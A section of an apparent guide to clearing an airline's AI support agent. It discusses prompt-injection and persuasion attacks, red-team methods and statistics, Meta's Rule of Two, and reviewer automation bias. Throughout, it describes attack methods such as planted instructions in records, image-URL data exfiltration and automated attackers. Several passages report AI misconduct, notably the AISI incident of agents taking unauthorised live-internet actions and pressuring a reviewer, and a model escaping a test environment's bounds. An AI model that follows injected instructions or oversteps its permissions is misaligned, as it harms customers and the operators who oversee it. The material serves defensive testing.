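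Nakash and colleagues then tried three defences. Telling the agent that the policy outranks anything a customer writes helped little. Repeating the whole policy before each of the agent's turns helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts helped most. Even against the best defence, CRAFT succeeded within four attempts on more than 80% of the tasks, averaged over the five models. More elaborate defences have also done badly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

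CRAFT is limited evidence. It used only twenty airline tasks, so the small differences in the table mean little. The customers were simulated, and the models are now old. The attackers also had the complete policy, including any parts a real company would keep internal. However, they did not learn from one conversation to the next, which real attackers can do.

### Two hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can usually write again from another address. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

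1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one email in a hundred to the airline's agent is an attack, which makes 200 attacks a week, and each attack has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a week is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Over five weeks, with 1,000 attacks, it is more than 99%. An agent that resists 99.5% of attacks will therefore probably fail within a week, so a red team shouldn't report its results the way a functional tester does.

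Real attempts are not independent. At CRAFT's 70% success rate per attempt, four independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.2% of the time. The actual figure was 85%, because the agent resisted all four attempts on three of the 20 tasks. If an attack fails because the agent handles that kind of request well, it will probably fail again. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern in repeated jailbreaking. Each prompt's success rate rises as it would with independent attempts, but the average over many prompts rises more slowly because a few prompts very rarely succeed.

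This can reduce the 63% considerably. Suppose there are ten tricks, and the agent never falls for nine of them but falls for the tenth 5% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%. If all 200 attempts in a week use the same trick, chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because nine of the ten tricks never work. But if the chosen trick is the one that works, the airline can expect about ten wrongful refunds that week instead of one. If the attackers divide their attempts evenly among the ten tricks, the chance of at least one success rises back to about 64%.

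An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the story may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each of the first 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of success and each of the next 100 has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

Attackers also learn from each other. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's defences with prompt injections. Players were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack within a week if it had succeeded against them than if it had failed, after adjustment for the text, the defence and several other factors. An attack that works on a competitor's agent on Monday could be used against the invented airline's agent on Tuesday, and its chance of working could be much higher than 0.5%.

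The 63% figure is too high for an attacker who repeats one bad idea and probably too low for one who learns from each attempt. The airline should worry more about the attacker who learns, because the refund tool pays out real money. Sending one prompt 200 times mostly measures that prompt, so the airline's red team should also vary its attacks and follow up on near misses.

### Attacks on 2026 models

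Newer models do much better on τ-bench than GPT-4o did, but they still give in to persistent customers. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents for an imaginary shop with 33 tools. Each of its 17 kinds of attack gave the simulated customer a plausible story and a list of tactics to try after a refusal, such as claiming that an earlier agent had already approved the request. Unlike CRAFT's attackers, these customers could not see the company's policy.

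Claude Opus 4.8 failed 28% of these attack conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 36%. When the simulated customer used the same facts but had no planned tactics, the failure rates were 12% and 22%.

The attack succeeded more often when the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, with failures rising to 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, the customer has the agent add an approved person to collect an order, then asks it to reissue a gift card to a new email address. The first request doesn't justify the second. Both models completed all 23 of the matching ordinary tasks when given them separately, so they would have scored perfectly on a functional test made up of those tasks.

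These percentages overstate how often the attacker won. Hashemi Rad and colleagues counted a failure if the agent took a forbidden action or if it never reached the safe outcome. In some conversations the attacker eventually gives up and asks for something permitted, and an agent that is by then too suspicious to help also fails. That is a fair way to judge a shop assistant, but because of this scoring and the difference in tasks, the gap between the 42% and CRAFT's 70% doesn't show that models have improved by 28 points.

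The averages also hide the worst result. Claude Opus 4.8 failed every scored conversation in which the attacker tried to change an account's recovery email and then reset the password. In a functional test, one weak category out of 17 might be tolerable. But an attacker who discovers that weakness will use nothing else, so a red team should report results for each kind of attack separately.

Pai and Xian found similar weaknesses in banking. Their four agents resisted between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks, and all four did worst against callers who wanted to move money for criminals. In some attacks, the caller admitted something damaging and then made a request that would otherwise have been acceptable. The results are preliminary, with one attempt per attack, a language model as the only judge, and no honest callers for comparison.

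Pai and Xian found that Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 64.5% of the attacks when they gave it the relevant policy documents, but only 51.0% when it had to find them itself. Searching for documents is an ordinary skill that a functional test can measure, but it also affects adversarial results, because an agent that can't find the rule against a transfer is easier to defraud.

### How long a result lasts

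A functional result goes out of date when the airline changes its agent or its fare rules, or when customers start asking about different things, as they would after a strike. The test itself can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, shop and telecom sets, as its *τ³-Bench* explains. If the airline shortens its refund deadline and forgets to update its test, an agent that correctly applies the new deadline will lose marks.

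A red-team result can go out of date even if the airline changes nothing, because someone can invent a better attack. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate rose from 28% to 42% of attack conversations when only the attack changed. A clearance record should therefore include the date and the kinds of attack the red team tried, so that the reviewer can tell which newer kinds the team didn't try.

### Why clearance needs both

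A red team looks for ways to make an agent break its rules, and it can easily overlook an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on τ-bench without any attackers and checked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, missing identity checks and ways around the policy. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. At the invented airline, the agent might refund $118 to a passenger who is owed $180. A red team trying to extract excessive refunds might never notice this underpayment, because the passenger has done nothing suspicious and the refund is well under the $200 cap.

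Functional testing has the opposite weakness, as the perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary tasks show. Adding more ordinary emails wouldn't fix this. A test with 50,000 emails from honest passengers would estimate the agent's error rate with them very precisely, but it would include no one who rewrites a forged note after each refusal.

Repairs made after an attack can damage ordinary service, so it is not enough to run the functional test once, early in development, and leave clearance to the red team. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two defences that check an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. One uses fixed rules, and the other asks a language model to compare the action with the policy and the conversation. Across the six models, the fixed rules reduced average failures from 39% to 31%, and the language model check reduced them to 30%.

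The language-model checker was slightly better at stopping attacks, but it made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. In a version of the test with more demanding customers, it reduced Claude Opus 4.8's failures from 51% to 46%, but the model's success on matching ordinary tasks fell from 89% to 74%. The agent also handed more customers to a human before they had attempted the attack. This happened in 19 conversations with the checker and one without it.

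To catch this, Hashemi Rad and colleagues use a score that links the two tests. An agent gets credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to its success on the matching honest requests. If it refuses a fraudulent refund but completes only half of the similar legitimate ones, it gets half a point. By this measure, adding the language-model checker lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43% to 35%.

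The airline can use the same idea without the formula. For every attack on the refund tool, it writes at least one honest request that looks similar, such as a real bereavement claim to go with the forged one. It runs the functional test first, including requests that the agent should refuse, to catch basic failures, such as giving refunds to anyone who asks, before the red team starts. The red team then attacks the version that passed. After each repair, testers rerun both the attacks and the honest requests, and the reviewer grants clearance only if the same version has passed both.

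## Deciding which agents and channels need clearance

Running both tests, and rerunning them after every repair, could take the airline's testers weeks, so the airline can't test every agent to the same level. It should list its agents and every route by which each one can reach an outsider before it assigns levels of testing. Otherwise, people will judge an agent by its purpose. For example, an agent that summarises complaints sounds internal even if it can also send calendar invitations to outsiders.

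### The inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends an inventory of pilot and production agents. Each entry lists the agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. For this policy, the airline needs two more columns, one for who can get text to the agent and one for how information can leave it.

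The airline will find most of its agents by asking every team to declare them, but it may miss ones like the gate-change agent that a regional office built and forgot about. It can look for undeclared agents by checking which accounts send mail through its servers, which staff hold keys to AI services, and which expense claims include AI subscriptions.

Entries also go out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

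### Routes that are easy to miss

Nobody forgets email or the chat window, but an agent may have several other ways to reach outsiders.

- **Calendar invitations.** The title and notes of a meeting hold free text, and the calendar sends them to every guest. An agent with no email tool can still write to anyone it can invite.
- **Code comments.** The matplotlib dispute began with a code submission to a public project. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the company's coding agent work without approval prompts on all his own code. When it reviews other people's code for him, he goes back to checking each review himself.
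- **Form submissions.** An agent that fills in a hotel's contact form has written to the hotel.
- **File uploads.** In an incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A list of the places where the agent was supposed to put files would not have included that site.
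- **Web requests that carry data.** To load a page or an image, software sends its address to the server that holds it. Suppose a hostile email persuades an agent to load an image from an address that ends with a passenger's name and booking code. The server's owner can then read both in the server's log, although the agent never wrote a message.

The airline's support agent has only three tools, so its list of channels is short. But the refund tool may be a second channel to outsiders if it lets the agent write the reference line that appears on a passenger's bank statement. One way to check the list is to run the agent for a day in a test environment that records every outgoing connection, and look for unexpected ones.

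### Contractors, templates and other companies' agents

The account a contractor uses is a better guide than the contract to whether a message is internal. The airline can treat a message to a company account as internal because it can delete the message or close the account. A message to the contractor's own address is external, even if the contractor works in the airline's office every day.

A fixed template is only as safe as its variable fields. A gate number from the flight database can do little harm unless it's wrong, but a name field can contain whatever someone typed when booking. An attacker could book a ticket under the name "Flight cancelled, call this number" and enter a stranger's email address, and the airline would send the scam from its own domain. A length limit and a ban on digits would stop most of this. If the language model writes one of the fields, such as the reason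 for a delay, the airline should treat the agent like any other that composes messages.

Messages to another company's agent are external too. If an airline's agent sends a wrong message to a hotel's agent, the mistake may do more harm than it would with a human recipient, because the hotel's agent could act on it before any person reads it. The hotel's reply is also text from outside, so the airline should record the connection as both an outbound channel and a source of untrusted input. The hotel may have cleared its own agent, but it did so against its own rules, not the airline's.

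An agent that only drafts messages for a person to approve is the hardest case. It is nominally exempt from clearance because it isn't autonomous, but approval covers only the message the reviewer sees. OpenAI points out that approving the message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route. A drafting agent that can also browse the web therefore still needs clearance for its web requests. The exemption also assumes that the reviewer would stop a bad draft.

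### When human approval stops being a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the problems that agents make worse.

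The evidence closest to the airline's case comes from a study of doctors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately (epocrates, a medical reference service). Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error (Medical Economics). The simulation was small and used invented patients, but the physicians were trained and knew the subject they were reading about.

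Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. The review also describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI system's ratings. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

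Anthropic has much more data from software development. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was using them to justify making the classifier the default, and because people may take less care in a vendor's test environment than with their own files. Still, an airline reviewer who has been approving drafts for hours is more like a tester late in a session than one at the start.

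Reviewers don't always accept AI drafts as written. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from a New York health system's logs that 75 healthcare professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots rarely adopted the drafts and nearly always edited those they sent. But how often clinicians use or change drafts doesn't show whether they catch errors, since a clinician can rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong dose in place.

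Fatigue isn't the only reason reviewers approve actions they should block. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve every action. Others set rules in advance (allow, ask or never), which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. Their block rate for overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The two designs differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless, but an airline can't assume that shortening the queue will make its reviewers proportionally more alert.

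The information shown to the reviewer also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file-handling problems and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval of everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Sending an email can never be undone, so that warning wouldn't help the airline's reviewers judge a particular draft. They need to see the recipient, the amount of any refund, and whose booking details the draft contains.

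The airline can test whether its reviewers catch bad drafts by planting some in the queue, with the mail system set to hold them back if someone clicks "send". A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because the drafts may be good. If reviewers stop 45 of 50 planted drafts, they are catching most bad drafts. If they stop seven, about the rate that Anthropic's testers managed, the agent is autonomous in practice and needs clearance. The planted drafts should be rare, since reviewers who expect an error in every fifth email will look harder than they normally would.

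Good review takes a lot of time even when it works. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns against turning doctors into an "AI janitor" who fixes mistakes all day. Organisations might require approval only for irreversible actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these made up a tiny fraction of agents' actions in Anthropic's research, and gives messages to external recipients as an example. That rule works for a coding agent that writes to an outsider once a week, but under it the airline would again have to review all 20,000 emails.

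### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, is a simple rule for deciding which agents need supervision. Meta adapted it from Willison's "lethal trifecta" and from a 2019 rule for programmers working on the Chromium browser. As Willison (2025) quotes it, their code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

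- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, Meta wants the agent's actions to be approved by a person or checked through "another reliable means of validation".

As with the trifecta, removing one property prevents an attack from being completed, even if the developer can't stop it from reaching the agent. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an assistant to forward the user's private emails. The attack fails if the assistant reads email only from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or can't email untrusted recipients until a person has checked the draft.

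Meta counts web requests and form submissions as channels to the outside. Its hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so it may not visit URLs it has constructed itself, and a person must confirm every booking or deposit. The URL restriction blocks the image trick described earlier.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could write only to places that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".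 Ayzenberg's answer resolves the objection, but the rule then depends on developers recognizing which systems are sensitive. A bot that posts on the airline's public account holds no secrets, so a developer could easily forget to count the account as a sensitive system.

Limiting the rule to one session creates another gap. Meta doesn't say whether an agent's own memory counts as state. If an agent saves a hostile instruction from Monday's email and reads it in a new session on Tuesday, the attack could succeed even though each session follows the rule. Similarly, Alhindi (2026) argues in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* that a team of agents can break the rule even when each agent follows it.

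Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Given how Anthropic's testers performed, blind confirmation is a serious weakness, because the rule's main remedy is human approval. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is dependable, and it probably is the best quick way to spot dangerous agents.

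The airline's agent has all three properties, so Meta's rule would not allow it to run unsupervised. A red-team test before release doesn't satisfy the rule, because the test validates the agent rather than each action. The airline's policy is more permissive than Meta's on this point.

The airline can reduce the risk with limits in its software. The booking lookup returns a record only if the email came from the address on that booking, replies go only to that address, refunds go only to the card used for payment, and each conversation gets a fresh session. A human colleague handles requests from relatives and travel agents. A hijacked agent could then reveal little to an attacker except the attacker's own itinerary. A dishonest passenger could still persuade the agent to issue a refund of up to $200, and a forged sender address could get past the lookup's address check if the mail system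 failed to catch it. These remaining risks are a better subject for clearance than the possible exposure of every booking.

### Four questions and three levels

The Rule of Two separates agents that need supervision from those that don't, but it doesn't determine how deeply to test an agent. Microsoft also wants organisations to match the depth of testing to the risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts individual actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. The airline can sort whole agents in much the same way, using three questions to judge how bad a fault could be.

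| Question | Basic check | Standard test | Full red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What private data does the agent see? | None | The recipient's own | Other people's, or company secrets |
| What can it commit the organisation to? | Nothing | Facts that people will act on | Payments, discounts or contracts |
| Can the organisation undo the effect? | Yes, before anyone relies on it | Usually, with a second message | No |

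The agent gets the highest level that any answer gives. An average would let a harmless answer cancel out a dangerous one.

The fourth question is who can write to the agent. If outsiders can't get free text to it, either directly or through documents and web pages, the level drops by one. That reduction applies only to the attacks. An agent that posts 50,000 loyalty statements from the airline's own database may have no attackers, but it could still send each statement to the wrong member, so functional testing has to catch that error.

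A basic check is the afternoon of work already suggested for the gate-change agent. A standard test adds automated attacks and a day or two of human work. In a full red team, people write attacks against the airline's own rules and follow up on attacks that almost worked.

| Agent | Who can write to it | Private data | Commitments | Undo | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline support agent | Anyone | Bookings | Refunds up to $200 | No, if it discloses an itinerary | Full |
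| Public FAQ bot | Anyone | None | Fare rules that customers act on | Usually | Standard |
| Sales agent that emails strangers | Anyone who replies, or whose website it reads | Prospects' details, sales notes | Discounts and promises | No | Full |
| Gate-change agent | Nobody, beyond a restricted name field | The recipient's flight | A gate that passengers walk to | Usually | Basic, after dropping one level |

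The FAQ bot needs a test because *Moffatt* began with a wrong answer to an ordinary question. This is the agent people are most likely to misjudge, and a team might skip its test because it has no secrets and no refund tool. Most of the test should check the bot's answers against the airline's published rules, with a shorter attempt to make it invent a discount. If someone later connects the bot to the booking system, it moves to the top level.

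The sales agent reaches the top level on all three questions about harm. Correcting an unwanted email doesn't help much, because the apology is another unwanted email. But before paying for a red team, the airline should check whether its rule on whom agents may contact allows this agent to operate.

### Too much in the top tier, or too little on the list

Putting every agent in the top tier creates a long queue for testing. Suppose the airline has 40 agents and one red team that needs three weeks for each full test. Testing them all would take 120 weeks, or more than two years, and many agents would have changed before the team reached them. If only five need the full test, ten need three days each and 25 need half a day each, the work takes about 24 weeks.

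People also find ways around slow controls. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward less governed alternatives. Similarly, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A sales team that has to wait until spring for clearance may paste its customer list into a tool bought on a personal card. The airline would then have a tool it hadn't tested, wasn't monitoring and couldn't switch off, which is worse than having an agent it knew about and had tested lightly.

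Leaving an agent off the list does more damage than placing it one tier too low. An agent in the wrong tier still has an owner and someone monitoring what it sends, so the airline may notice the mistake and move it up, but nobody is monitoring an unlisted agent. The airline should therefore make registration very easy, perhaps with a ten-minute form and a same-day answer for basic agents, and set its mail servers to refuse messages from any agent that isn't on the list.

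## Running the red-team exercise

The airline's support agent belongs in the top tier, so it gets the full red team, which takes about three weeks. The first week is mostly preparation, because a tester who starts attacking immediately will probably break something within hours, then spend hours arguing with the developers about whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

### Rules a tester can check

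The airline's instructions to its agent probably say something like "protect customers' privacy". A tester can't check that, because it doesn't settle whether the agent may, for example, confirm that a booking exists. A testable version would be "The agent reveals nothing about a booking, including whether it exists, except to the email address on that booking." If two people reading the same conversation disagree about whether the agent broke the rule, the airline should rewrite the rule before the test starts.

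The airline also has to decide how to count failed attempts. Suppose the agent tries to pay $900 and the refund tool blocks the payment because of the $200 cap. No money has moved, so the attack hasn't succeeded, but testers should record a near miss. The agent misjudged the request and only the cap stopped the payment, and someone may raise the cap next year.

Most rules can come from documents the company already has to follow. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew over 300 kinds of risk from more than 60 policies and laws, then wrote 3,876 malicious goals for an automated attacker that tries to misuse AI agents. The attacks take place in more than 50 simulated services they built, such as email and payment systems, and each goal has a program that checks whether the attacker achieved it.

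Their customer-service goals fall into six groups: revealing another customer's data, obtaining improper refunds or credits, acting on another customer's account, cancelling orders in bulk, sending hostile emails, and stating company policies that don't exist. This list is a good first draft for the airline, which would need to add sending messages to the wrong person and could drop bulk cancellations because its agent has no tool for them.

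### Opponents and their aims

Next, the airline lists who might attack the agent, what they want and what they already know.

- A dishonest passenger wants a refund that the fare rules don't allow. This person has a real booking and has read the published rules.
- A professional fraudster wants as many refunds as possible and can write from hundreds of addresses.
- A stalker wants one passenger's itinerary, and may know that passenger's name, birthday and home town.
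- A prankster wants a screenshot of the agent insulting someone or promising free flights.
- A scammer wants the agent to send a message to somebody else, because people trust email from the airline.

What testers know affects the results. In a public competition in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers saw the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to work. The airline could give its testers only public information for the first half of the week, then show them the agent's instructions. Instructions leak, so the airline needs to know whether the agent stays safe when attackers have read them.

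### A copy that can't reach anyone

Testers attack a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, tools and filters as the one the airline intends to release. Testing the same model in different software isn't enough. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as a customer-service agent in two software frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. The same attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time in Claude Code and 17.9% in OpenClaw.

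The copy needs invented passengers with plausible histories, including missed connections, split bookings and refunds already paid. It should return to the same starting state after every attempt, or a refund from one will distort the results of the next.

The test system must also be unable to reach real people. A red team tries to make the agent write to the wrong person, and on a live system a successful attack would deliver that message. Even a failed attack can lead the agent to send a stranger something odd.

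The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a much more serious version of this problem in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

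The agents didn't break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to keep away from real people. The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

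The airline's agent has three tools and a much more routine job, so it is unlikely to do anything similar. But AISI's conclusion that containment shouldn't depend on a model's good behaviour applies to any test. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

For the airline, sealing the copy means replacing the outgoing mail server with one that stores messages without delivering them, and replacing the payment system with a dummy ledger. The copy holds no working passwords for live systems, and the network blocks every other connection. The invented passengers should have email addresses on domains reserved for testing, because a made-up address on any other domain may belong to a real person.

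Someone should also monitor the test environment's isolation during the test. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Who does the attacking

| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Mostly salaries, and they need little briefing | Know the airline's odd cases, but tend to reuse familiar ideas | Weak if they report to the manager who wants to launch |
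| Outside specialists | High daily fees, plus time to learn the rules | Have seen other companies' failures, but stop when the contract ends | Better, though they may want to be hired again |
| Public competition | Prizes, a platform and judges | The widest range of ideas, unevenly spread | Good, because participants earn money by finding faults |
| Automated attacker | Expensive to build, cheap to run | Thousands of variations, mostly on known ideas | Depends on who chooses its goals and reads the results |

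Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the best-known public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI's sponsorship. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the test. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat.

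The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks, not counting the platform and the judging. An airline needs to find only perhaps twenty different faults, each with a clear explanation.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up in which attackers had to hide what they had done from the user. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. A small number of skilled people probably had a disproportionate effect on the results, which matters when hiring testers.

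Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026. It has also started a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that companies use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These events mostly compare models. To enter its own agent, the airline would have to let strangers practise on a copy, and they would keep whatever they learned.

AI companies paid for competitions that tested their own models, which can compromise independence. In the follow-up, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so nobody could deliberately favour one company.

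Automated attackers are the newest option. Chen and colleagues give theirs a malicious goal and the program that checks for success. The attacker looks up what worked on similar goals, chooses from more than 200 strategies, and attacks. If the attack fails, a second component reads the agent's response and suggests why, and the attacker tries again up to ten times. In tests on customer-records software, 37% of attacks succeeded on the first try, more than 85% within three tries, and nearly all within ten.

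Building it took a team of 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months and $120,000 in fees for using AI models, although these figures include the simulated services and thousands of ordinary tasks. An airline testing one agent doesn't need to repeat this work, because it can rent a tool or adapt a free one, such as the one Chen and colleagues have published.

The airline would do best to combine an automated attacker, which can make a large number of attempts, with two outside specialists, who can spend a week on attacks that need patience. Someone on the support desk who knows which bookings confuse new staff can help the specialists. None of them should report to the manager in charge of the launch.

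### What automated attacks found in customer service

Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and framework on customer-service tasks. They first gave each agent the malicious goals in plain words. The agents refused almost all of them, with average attack success rates between 0% and 4.2%. Plain requests worked only for improper refunds and credits, where GPT-5.4 granted a quarter of them. A refund looks the same whether or not the customer deserves it, so an agent can't spot an improper one without checking the rules.

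The average success rate of the automated attacker's refined attacks ranged from 1.3% against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 70.2% against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework. The two agents completed 91.4% and 91.3% of the ordinary tasks, so they would have scored about the same on a functional test. Attackers got GPT-5.2 to state a false company policy every time, and to pay an improper refund or credit in 95% of attempts.

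This doesn't show that Claude is 50 times safer, because the attacker refined every attack against GPT-5.1 and Chen and colleagues kept only those that worked there. It's no surprise that they also worked on GPT-5.2. Attacks refined against Claude would probably succeed more than 1.3% of the time. The results are better evidence that an attack developed on one company's agent can work on another's. Against Gemini 3 Pro, which another company makes, 75.1% of attacks succeeded when they arrived through tools or stored data while an innocent customer was asking for help.

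Some of these attackers could also rewrite the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do, which a passenger can't. Attacks that used only the customer's own message succeeded 30.6% of the time, averaged over the eight agents. When attackers could also plant text in records the agent would read, the figure was 62.5%. The two groups of attacks used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason for the airline's testers to try every field a passenger can fill in, not only the body of the email.

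The travel tasks are closer to the airline's business, although their agents book trips for a user instead of answering complaints. The results show that an agent that can't complete the many steps of booking a trip can still do harm, which may take only one step. GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the ordinary travel tasks, yet it carried out 54.3% of the direct attacks.

### Test results from model makers

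The airline will also see robustness figures from its model's supplier. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, in which the model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. If the airline's agent failed at the same 2.87% rate, about six of the 200 attacks a week assumed earlier would succeed.

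Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But the failure rate on scenarios similar to the 129 tested could still be about 2%, and the browser result is for Anthropic's own software, with its own protections around the model.

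Results for the same model can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat later reported that safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%.

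These figures are more useful for choosing between two models than for clearing the airline's agent, because none of the settings involves an inbox of refund requests.

### Deciding whether the agent broke a rule

Reading the conversations from 2,000 attempts would be tedious, so testers can use rule-based checks, which are programs that look at what the agent did. For refunds, the check compares the dummy ledger with a list of what each invented passenger is owed. For privacy, testers can give every passenger a unique loyalty number and search the outgoing mail for numbers that don't belong to the recipient.

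Such checks give the same result every time, but they can be too narrow. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attacker wants a payment of $2,500. If the agent pays $2,400, the researchers' program records only partial success, which counts as a failed attack. A search for loyalty numbers would miss an email containing "your sister lands on Thursday evening".

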